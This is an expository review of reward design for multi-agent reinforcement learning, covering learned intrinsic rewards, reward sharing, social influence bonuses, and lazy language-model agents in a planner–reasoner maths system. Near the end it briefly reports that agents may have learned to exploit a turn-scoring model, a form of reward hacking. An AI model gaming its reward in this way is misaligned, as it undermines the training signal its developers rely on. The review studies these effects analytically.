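Tuning weights still requires someone to decide what to reward. *LIIR* (Du, Han and colleagues, 2019) removes that step by learning a separate reward function for each agent from experience. Each agent trains on the team reward plus its learned reward, with a fixed weight setting the balance between them. The algorithm adjusts the learned rewards to make the agents' policy updates raise the team's return. *LIIR* builds on *On Learning Intrinsic Rewards for Policy Gradient Methods* (2018), which describes a similar method for single agents that improved learning in all 15 Atari games tested.

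Du and colleagues tested the method on StarCraft II battles. Reviewers for NeurIPS 2019, which published the paper, noted that the method beat the best existing ones in these battles and that different agents learned different rewards. Later researchers kept the learned rewards but changed the details. *AIIR-MIX* (2023) replaces the simple sum of individual and team rewards with a learned combination that can change during a battle, and *Learning Individual Intrinsic Reward in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) adds human expertise.

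A language model can also write the rewards. *Large Language Model Guided Incentive Aware Reward Design* (Urgun and Gungor, 2026) tested this in Overcooked, a game in which two cooks share a kitchen and earn 20 points for each soup they deliver. In each of two rounds, the language model wrote four short programs that gave each cook its own shaping reward. The researchers trained a new team with each program and selected programs by soup points alone. Before the second round, the language model received the scores and measurements of how the cooks had worked together.

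| Kitchen | Soup reward only | Best program, round 1 | Best program, round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | 148 | 180 | 188 |
| Forced Coordination | 32 | 55 | 103 |
| Coordination Ring | 13 | 102 | 153 |
| Asymmetric Advantages | 231 | 322 | 381 |

The scores count only points from soup, not the shaping rewards. The largest relative gains came in Coordination Ring, where the cooks can block each other, and in Forced Coordination, where they have to pass ingredients to each other. In Forced Coordination, the later programs also divided the shaping rewards more evenly between the cooks, so both had a reason to learn their part of the handover.

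Urgun and Gungor gave the programs an advantage by comparing the best of several training runs with a baseline. Chance could account for some of the 40-point gain in Cramped Room, but it is unlikely to explain the rise from 13 to 153. A paper in *Proceedings of the 2nd Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reduced this problem by using three random seeds to choose the weights on its reward components and ten additional seeds to evaluate each method.

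*LIIR* and the Overcooked search are both meant to raise the team's return, but they can lead to different rewards. If both warehouse firms are on Speed, the team's reward falls when A first tries Space, so an update that follows the immediate change, as in *LIIR*, would give A a bonus for Speed. If the designer instead trained a new team with each possible bonus, a bonus of 2 for Space would do better. *LIIR* follows the effect of changing A's policy, while full retraining also includes B's response. However, full retraining requires the designer to train a whole team to test each bonus.

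### When the agents' interests partly conflict

So far, the designer has cared only about the team's success. In a social dilemma, each agent has its own reward and can gain at the others' expense. In *The Importance of Credo in Multiagent Learning*, Radke, Larson and Brecht (2023) studied populations of agents divided into teams. Each agent's training reward was a weighted mix of its own reward, its team's average and the whole population's average. They call the set of weights a credo.

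Radke and colleagues first tested 25 agents, in five teams of five, on a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. Cooperating reduced an agent's reward by 1 and increased its partner's by 5. They calculate that when each agent receives only its team's average reward, cooperating is worthwhile only if the chance of meeting a teammate is at least 1/3. The chance in the experiment was 0.2, but nearly all the agents learned to cooperate with everyone, including members of other teams. Individual rewards could not improve on full sharing in this game, because agents that shared all their rewards already reached the best possible result.

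Individual rewards did produce better results in Cleanup. Six agents, in three teams of two, live beside a river and an orchard. An agent earns 1 for each apple it collects and nothing for cleaning the river, but apples stop growing if the river gets too dirty. The researchers tried 21 sets of weights, with eight training runs for each, and the table shows four of these sets.

| Weight on own reward | Weight on team average | Weight on population average | Average reward per agent |
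|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 230.3 |
| 0.2 | 0 | 0.8 | 305.5 |
| 0.2 | 0.8 | 0 | 299.4 |
| 0.4 | 0.6 | 0 | 249.8 |

Agents that put a weight of 0.2 on their own reward earned 33% more than agents under full sharing if they shared the rest with the whole population, and 30% more if they shared it only with their teammate. Agents rewarded only for their own results earned the least. All six agents used the same weights, which add up to 1, so the mix redistributes the rewards without changing their total. The higher scores therefore reflect better results in the game.

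In a typical run with full sharing, four agents cleaned and only two picked apples. Each cleaner received a share of every apple and had little reason to change. When each agent's own reward was given a weight of 0.2, two agents cleaned and four picked. Under full sharing, an apple is worth 1/6 of a point to every agent. With the individual weight, it is worth 1/3 to the picker and about 0.13 to everyone else. This was enough to get two more agents to pick apples, while the remaining cleaners still earned enough from the others' apples to keep cleaning.

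Agents that share all their rewards would also earn more if they divided the work in this way, but they didn't learn to do so. The result therefore doesn't mean that full sharing gives agents the wrong goal. The agents learned independently, and a centralised training method might have found the better division. Individual rewards in Cleanup also count towards the population's total, whereas a football player's reward for a pass doesn't count towards the score. An agent that picks apples for itself still adds to the total, as long as enough others clean the river.

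### How many teammates should share?

Sharing rewards among fewer agents can also help. In an earlier experiment with six agents in Cleanup, *Exploring the Benefits of Teams in Multiagent Learning* (Radke, Larson and Brecht, 2022) found that two teams of three and three teams of two both earned more than six separate agents or one team of six.

Radke, Larson and colleagues (2023) tried to explain such results in *Towards a Better Understanding of Learning with Multiagent Teams*. Suppose agents can collect a reward in one room only after someone presses a switch in another. An agent gets no immediate reward of its own for pressing the switch, but if it shares rewards with teammates, it may receive part of what one of them collects while it is pressing the switch. This is more likely in a larger team, but a larger team also gives each agent more rewards unrelated to its own actions.

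Radke and colleagues prove that a team's average reward varies less as the team grows and approaches a constant. They conclude that the information it carries falls to zero, but this requires a further assumption, such as that the learner cannot detect very small differences in reward. If each agent earns 0 or 1 by tossing a coin, one agent's reward carries 1 bit of information, while the average of four agents' rewards carries about 2 bits because it can take more values. The information the average carries about each agent's own action does fall, from 1 bit for an agent alone to 0.22 bits in a team of four and about 0.007 bits in a team of 100.

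The experiments covered teams of different sizes in several environments. In a small game based on the switch example, a single agent earned 25.2% of the best possible reward and a team of two earned 66.5%, while larger teams gained little more or did worse. In Cleanup, teams of two or four had the highest average reward per agent. Two of the cleaners in a team of four divided the river between them, but in a team of six, two cleaners often worked on the same stretch. In Neural MMO, where agents have to gather both food and water, teams of two to four did best.

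Each environment in these experiments had only one team, so a larger team also meant more agents competing for the same apples or food. Because scores are averaged per agent, a larger team could collect more in total but score lower. The earlier Cleanup experiment is better evidence about sharing rewards because the population always had six agents and only the teams changed.

### Why do individual rewards help?

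Individual rewards may help by giving agents a clearer signal, encouraging them to divide the work, or leading them to explore more useful behaviour. In football, exploration seems the most likely explanation, because the individual rewards led players towards the ball and the goal, and players without them eventually scored just as often. Frequent feedback was not enough by itself, since adding the individual rewards to the team reward lowered the final score.

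In Cleanup, the effects of a clearer learning signal and a better division of work are hard to separate. An agent that gets a small individual reward for the apples it picks can learn more easily that picking them is rewarded, and this may lead the agents to divide the work better. Radke and colleagues suggest that full sharing made it too hard for agents to work out their own contribution, but they did not test this separately.

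An experiment could test this by training agents with a small individual weight until four of them pick apples, then switching to full sharing. If the agents kept the same roles, the individual reward would have been needed only to find those roles, and a designer could safely fade it out. If two pickers went back to cleaning, the agents would need the individual reward permanently. Radke and colleagues kept the weights fixed within each experiment, so their results do not show which would happen.

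## What happens when agents are rewarded for influencing teammates?

An agent rewarded for changing what its teammates do can learn to send them useful signals. But it earns the same reward for changes that don't help, so it may give up some of the team's reward to gain more influence. Researchers have tried to prevent this by rewarding only certain kinds of influence. A recent study used an influence reward to stop language models from leaving the work to their teammates.

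### Measuring influence on a teammate's action

Jaques, Lazaridou and colleagues (2018), in *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, proposed a social influence reward. At each step, an agent receives

α × e + β × c,

where e is its reward from the environment, c is its influence, and α and β are weights.

To calculate the influence on one teammate, the algorithm starts with the probabilities of the teammate's actions given what the agent actually did. It then works out the same probabilities for every action the agent could have taken and averages them, giving more weight to the actions the agent was more likely to choose. The influence is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one distribution differs from another:

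c = Σ P(b | a) ln [ P(b | a) / P(b) ].

Here a is the agent's action, P(b) is the averaged probability of the teammate's action b, and the sum covers all of the teammate's actions. If there are several teammates, the algorithm adds up the influence on each.

Suppose firm A chooses Space or Speed by tossing a coin. Firm B sees the choice and then chooses Space 90% of the time if A chose Space and 50% of the time if A chose Speed. On average, B chooses Space 70% of the time. A's influence is 0.9 ln(0.9/0.7) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.3), or about 0.12, when it chooses Space, and about 0.09 when it chooses Speed. If B ignored A's choice, both numbers would be zero.

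The average of this influence over the agent's own actions equals the mutual information between the two agents' actions, which measures how much knowing one action helps predict the other. The calculation changes the agent's action while holding the teammate's policy fixed, so it measures a post-policy effect on the teammate's action rather than on the team's reward. If the firms choose at the same time, A's influence is always zero, so the influence reward gives A no reason to leave Speed–Speed.

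### Why influence might help agents cooperate

Jaques and colleagues argue that agents cannot coordinate without influencing each other. For example, two agents that move an object together have to respond to each other's movements.

They also expect the reward to reduce the noise that teammates' actions add to an agent's learning signal. If the agents' actions depend on each other, part of this noise becomes predictable. The variance that remains after conditioning on teammates' actions is, on average, no larger than the total variance.

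Neither argument shows that more influence is always better. Jaques and colleagues acknowledge that an agent could influence others without cooperating, and that the result may depend on the task and the balance between the two rewards.

### Experiments with a box and apples

In the simplest experiment, one of two agents was trapped in a box, and the other could either release it or eat from an unlimited supply of apples. An ordinary learning agent never opened the box. An agent with the influence reward opened it in 88% of runs, usually within the first few steps, because only a free teammate could respond to its actions. Opening the box also helped the group, but the agent would have had a similar incentive to release a teammate that went on to cause damage.

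The main experiments used five agents in Cleanup, the game with the river and the orchard, and in Harvest, where apples grow back more slowly if few are left nearby. In both games, each agent was rewarded for the apples it collected itself, not through a shared team reward. The table shows the group's final total reward. Inequity aversion, an earlier method, penalises agents when their rewards differ too much from those of the group.

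| Method | Cleanup | Harvest |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary individual rewards | 89 | 485 |
| Inequity aversion | 275 | 750 |
| Influence through actions | 190 | 1,073 |
| Influence through messages | 166 | 951 |
| Influence estimated by each agent | 392 | 588 |

All three versions of the influence reward did better than ordinary individual rewards, but none beat inequity aversion in both games. The version in the last row beat it in Cleanup, and the other two beat it in Harvest.

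These scores come from the best settings the researchers found for each method, with five random seeds. In Harvest, they left out runs in which one agent never learned to collect apples, because one fewer picker raises the group's total. Agents given the influence reward still scored higher when the researchers averaged over the five best settings and when they adjusted the totals for inequality.

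In one Cleanup run, the influence reward led an agent to walk only when it was going to pick an apple and to stand still otherwise. Its movements therefore signaled to a teammate that could not see the orchard whether there were any apples. Agents that could see their teammates' actions but received no influence reward did better than ordinary agents and worse than agents with the reward.

The researchers also trained agents on a nearly shared reward, in which each agent received its own reward plus up to twice the sum of the others' rewards. The best weight on the others' rewards was 0.85 in both games, and these agents also achieved higher group totals. In every Cleanup solution with a total above 20, at least one agent earned zero or less. This would not matter to a designer who cares only about the total. The influence reward's practical advantage is that agents do not need to know what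 their teammates earn.

In the first version, the algorithm needs access to the teammates' policies, and agents with the influence reward can influence only agents without it. In the last row's version, each agent learns to predict its teammates' next actions and uses these predictions to estimate its own influence. It receives the influence reward only for teammates it can see, because its predictions about them are more accurate. Jaques and colleagues note that this may encourage agents to stay close together.

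### Influence through messages

In the second version, agents can also send each other symbols. The influence reward trains only the policy that chooses the symbols, while the policy that chooses actions learns only from the environment's reward. A listener can ignore any message, so Jaques and colleagues expect messages to influence the listener only when they help it earn more reward. In Cleanup, the best results came from training the message policy on influence alone, with α = 0.

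Agents whose teammates influenced them more also tended to earn more reward. The correlation was 0.67 in Cleanup and 0.34 in Harvest, across 100 combinations of settings and random seeds. This fits the hypothesis that the messages were useful, although some settings may have made agents better at both responding to messages and collecting apples.

With individual rewards, a message that helps the listener can still harm the group. In Harvest, for example, a message that leads the listener to the last few apples in an area may raise the listener's reward but stop new apples from growing. A shared reward removes this conflict because it gives the listener a reason to respond only in ways that help the team. The argument also depends on repeated contact, because teammates will learn to ignore an agent that keeps sending misleading messages but may not have time to do so in a single encounter.

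Messages do not affect the team's reward directly, but an agent that influences its teammates through its actions may have to choose a worse action to do so.

### When B copies A

Suppose B sees and copies A's choice, and both firms receive the team sum. If A chooses Space with probability p, the team gets 18 with probability p and 10 otherwise, for an average of 10 + 8p. B also chooses Space with probability p, so A's influence is ln(1/p) when A chooses Space and ln(1/(1 − p)) when A chooses Speed. The rarer choice has more influence because B's response to it differs more from what B usually does.

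If A always chooses Space, the team gets 18 every time, but A's influence is zero because there is no alternative to average over. A's choice still matters, since the team would lose 8 points if someone set it to Speed. If A tosses a coin, its influence reaches the maximum of ln 2, or about 0.69, but the team averages only 14.

With α = 1, A's average reward is

10 + 8p + β[ −p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p) ],

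which is highest when p = 1/(1 + e^(−8/β)). The table shows the results for different weights on influence.

| Weight on influence (β) | A chooses Space | A's average influence | Team average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0 | 18 |
| 2 | 98% | 0.09 | 17.9 |
| 4 | 88% | 0.37 | 17.0 |
| 8 | 73% | 0.58 | 15.8 |
| 80 | 52% | 0.69 | 14.2 |

When β = 8 and A chooses Space 73% of the time, A earns about 20.5 from either choice. Space gives 18 from the task and 2.5 from influence, while Speed gives 10 from the task and 10.5 from influence. The team loses just over 2 points on average, even though B always chooses the best response for the team.

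Any positive weight on influence makes A choose Speed occasionally, because a very rare choice has very high influence. When B copies A perfectly, the influence reward equals an entropy bonus, a common reward for unpredictable actions that encourages agents to explore. A designer could use the influence reward early in training and then reduce its weight to zero. Jaques and colleagues instead raised the weight gradually, but they kept it fairly small in the first version, where the best values were 0.146 for Cleanup and 0.224 for Harvest.

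Influence also does not depend on whether the teammate's response is good or bad. If B always did the opposite of A, the team would get 9 whatever A chose, but A's influence would be the same as when B copies A. By contrast, the agent-specific effects of Triantafyllou and colleagues measure how a teammate's response changes the outcome.

### Rewarding the ability to influence

One way to avoid rewarding A for choosing Speed is to reward an agent for being able to influence its teammates, whatever it then does. For example, a robot can affect another robot's movements if it is close by and in the other's path, but not if it is far away. Du, Ye and colleagues (2023) developed a method based on this idea in *Situation-Dependent Causal Influence-Based Cooperative Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning*.

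The algorithm supposes that the agent chooses its action uniformly at random, and calculates the mutual information between that action and a teammate's next state. Each agent receives the shared team reward plus a bonus, which is a small weight times the sum of this mutual information over its teammates. In the copying game, the bonus is proportional to ln 2 whatever A's policy is, so it adds the same amount to both of A's options, and A still does best by always choosing Space.

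In longer tasks, the bonus can still conflict with the team's objective, because an agent can earn it repeatedly by staying where it could affect a teammate. A robot might stay in another robot's path, for example. Jaques and colleagues describe earlier research on a similar problem, in which computer opponents that maximised their potential effect on a player's future tended to stay near the player.

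Du and colleagues tested their method in simulated tasks where agents chased prey, covered landmarks or spread out along a line. They compared it with the same learning algorithm without a bonus, with the social influence reward and with another method based on mutual information. Their method scored highest in most tasks, but its advantage was small with four predators, and one of the other methods matched it when three agents had to form a line.

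In the chase with five predators, estimating influence from the actions in the replay buffer instead of from uniformly random actions lowered the team's reward, probably because the stored actions came from a mixture of old policies. The best weight on the influence bonus was 0.01, and both smaller and larger weights gave worse results.

Agents that maximise their ability to affect the future do not always cooperate. In *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups*, Shah, Polani and colleagues (2026) studied agents that maximised their empowerment, the greatest possible mutual information between an agent's actions and its own future state. In one test, two agents each controlled a pendulum, and an elastic tendon connected the tips. When the agents were about equally strong, both could swing their pendulums upright. When one was much stronger, it held its own pendulum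 upright and used the tendon to restrain the other.

The result changed when one agent maximised the other's empowerment instead of its own. The other agent could then reach the upright position even at strengths where it could not do so alone. Neither agent had a task reward, so the experiment does not show how well empowerment works as a bonus added to a team reward.

### Tying influence to the team's reward

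Another approach considers the value of changing a teammate's behaviour. *Influence-Based Multi-Agent Exploration* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2020) describes two bonuses for tasks with rare rewards. The first, EITI, rewards an agent for affecting what happens to its teammates next. The second, EDTI, also accounts for how this changes the teammates' expected returns.

One test task shows why rewarding influence can help. Two agents start in the same room and earn a reward only when both have reached another room. The door between the rooms opens only while an agent stands on a switch, so the first agent through has to hold it open for the second from the other side. Blocking the doorway would also affect where a teammate can go, but it wouldn't help the team earn the reward.

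A simplified version of a value-based bonus works well in the copying game. Suppose A's bonus is B's reward minus the average reward B would get over A's possible choices. If A chooses Space with probability p, the bonus is 8(1 − p) for Space and −8p for Speed. Space therefore always earns A 8 more than Speed, which matches the difference in the team's reward. The bonus must keep its sign, because a bonus based only on the size of the change would again reward the rarer choice more.

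Value-based bonuses need a good estimate of the teammate's return, which is hard to get before the team has earned its first reward. Wang and colleagues also tried a version of EDTI that leaves the task's reward out of this estimate. This version can guide agents before they have earned any reward, but it encourages influence regardless of whether it helps with the task.

In *Causality Detection for Efficient Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Pina, De Silva and Artaud (2023) link each agent directly to the team's reward instead of to its teammates' behaviour. Their method estimates whether an agent's observations are causally related to the team reward and reduces the agent's credit if they are not. They found that this improved both the team's results and the agents' individual abilities in several environments.

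*Lazy Agents* (Liu, Pu and colleagues, 2023) introduces LAIES, a method that instead rewards agents for affecting external states, the parts of the environment outside the agents. It defines a fully lazy agent by the causal effect of its actions on these states. A learned model predicts how the external states would have changed if the agents had acted differently. The algorithm then gives one reward for an agent's individual effect and another for the agents' collaborative effect. LAIES is one of the two methods that Liu, Wang and colleagues later compared with targeted intervention.

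LAIES achieved the best results at the time on several tasks, including versions of StarCraft and football with rare rewards. In football, an agent that affects the ball is more likely to discover how to score than one that stands still. But an agent can affect the ball just as much by moving it towards its own team's goal, so agents still have to learn from the team reward which effects are useful.

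### Lazy agents in teams of language models

Laziness also occurs in teams of language models that take turns. *Unlocking the Power of Multi-Agent LLM for Reasoning* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025; presented at ICLR 2026) studied ReMA, a system in which one agent plans how to solve a maths problem and another carries out the reasoning. Both agents use the same model with different instructions. Every turn gets the same training signal, which depends only on whether the final answer is correct.

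In one example, the team had to count the ways to arrange the letters of "ELLIPSE". The planner noticed that the word has two Ls but missed the second E, and calculated 7!/2! = 2,520. The reasoner replied with a blank message and then gave 2,520 as the final answer. The correct answer is 7!/(2! × 2!) = 1,260. A team trained with the researchers' new method got this answer because its planner asked the reasoner to count the letters instead of doing the calculation itself.

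To measure laziness, Zhang and colleagues block the language model's attention to one agent's message, so the model can't use that message. They then measure how much the model's predictions for the next message change, using the same kind of divergence as the social influence reward. If the predictions hardly change, the message had little influence.

Before training, both agents had substantial influence. After standard training, the reasoner had much less than the planner. Instructions against trivial replies reduced the gap but did not restore the reasoner's original influence. The table shows the percentage of the 500 maths problems in MATH500 that teams using a 7-billion-parameter model solved.

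| Team | MATH500 score |
|---|---|
| Untrained | 75.0 |
| Standard training | 74.4 |
| Standard training and a prompt against trivial replies | 75.6 |
| New method | 78.4 |

The drop from 75.0 to 74.4 is only three problems, so it could easily be due to chance. Still, training on maths problems didn't improve the score. The new method solved 20 more problems than standard training.

### Why the agents become lazy

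Zhang and colleagues blame the way the training rule divides the signal for each turn by the number of turns, T, to avoid favouring long conversations. Suppose two successful conversations start the same way, but one ends after two turns and the other after six. If their signals are otherwise equal, each turn gets a weight of 1/2 in the short conversation and 1/6 in the long one, so training reinforces the short conversation three times as strongly. More generally, the short conversation gets the larger update unless the undivided signal in the long one is at least T_long/T_short times as large.

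In the first 20 training steps, conversations with blank or copied replies had fewer turns on average than the others. A rule that favours short conversations could therefore also favour laziness.

However, this explanation is incomplete. Zhang and colleagues write that the rule penalises short conversations less when the answer is wrong, but their formula implies that it penalises them more, because dividing by a smaller number enlarges penalties as well as rewards. If short and long conversations succeed equally often, and the signal averages zero over all attempts at a problem, the larger rewards and penalties for short conversations cancel on average.

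The bias can still arise after a good plan. Most attempts then succeed, so blank and useful replies both receive a positive signal on average, and a blank reply receives a larger one if it ends the conversation sooner. After a bad plan, the same rule penalises a blank reply more heavily. This would teach the reasoner to be lazy mainly when the planner has produced a good plan.

### Rewarding influential messages

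The new method removes the division by T and adds a reward for influence. For each message, the algorithm compares how likely the model was to write the next message with and without the earlier one in its history. It averages the result over messages from other attempts that have nearly the same meaning, so the reward depends less on the exact wording. Zhang and colleagues call this measure "Shapley-inspired", but it doesn't average over groups of agents as a Shapley value does.

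The formula in the paper seems to have the wrong sign, because it subtracts the log probability with the message from the log probability without it. If a message raises the probability of the next message from 0.1 to 0.5, the formula gives ln(0.1/0.5), or about −1.6, so a helpful message would lower the agent's signal. The agents' influence rose during training, so the program probably used the opposite sign.

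The reasoner can also discard its earlier messages and start again. It earns a reward for restarting if removing those messages makes the model more confident in a correct final answer or less confident in a wrong one. The base model rarely restarted by itself, so the researchers first trained it on examples in which GPT-4o had inserted mistakes followed by a restart.

The algorithm puts the task result, the influence and the restart reward on a common scale, then adds them with weights of 1, 0.1 and 0.1. The researchers also removed each part of the method in turn. The table shows the percentage of problems solved on four maths tests.

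| Method | AIME 2024 | AMC 2023 | Gaokao 2023 | OlympiadBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 20.0 | 62.5 | 65.2 | 52.3 |
| Still dividing by T | 13.3 | 55.0 | 63.6 | 47.9 |
| No influence reward | 13.3 | 52.5 | 63.4 | 45.3 |
| No restarts | 16.7 | 57.5 | 63.9 | 50.6 |
| Standard training | 13.3 | 50.0 | 57.9 | 42.6 |

Removing the influence reward lowered the scores at least as much as removing any other part. The AIME test has only 30 problems, so the difference between 20.0 and 13.3 is two problems. The seven-point drop on OlympiadBench, which has more problems, is better evidence that the influence reward helped.

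Under standard training, the reasoner's influence fell almost to zero and the planner's grew. With the new method, both agents' influence increased. This was expected because the method rewards influence directly, so the test scores are stronger evidence that the agents worked together better. Training was also more stable. In the 7-billion-parameter model, the reward collapsed to zero after about 150 steps of standard training but kept improving under the new method.

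The researchers also compared the teams with a single agent trained on the same kind of problems. The table shows the average score on seven maths tests for three model sizes.

| Model size (parameters) | Single agent | Standard team training | New method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | 45.7 | 42.6 | 48.1 |
| 7 billion | 55.1 | 52.0 | 58.4 |
| 14 billion | 58.1 | 57.2 | 62.5 |

Teams with standard training did worse than a single agent at every size, while teams with the new method did better. However, the single 14-billion-parameter agent scored slightly higher than the team using the new method on the two easiest tests.

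Zhang and colleagues also tried using a separate model to score the quality of each turn, but training collapsed after 30 steps. They suggest that the agents learned to exploit the scores. However, the formula in the paper adds the score to the importance weight instead of the reward. If the code did the same, this mistake could have caused the collapse.

Like the social influence reward, the new method's bonus does not depend on whether a message is correct. In the "ELLIPSE" example, the planner's mistake strongly influenced the final answer because the reasoner copied it. The task reward discourages such mistakes and has ten times the weight of the bonus, so a team gains little from a message that is influential but wrong.
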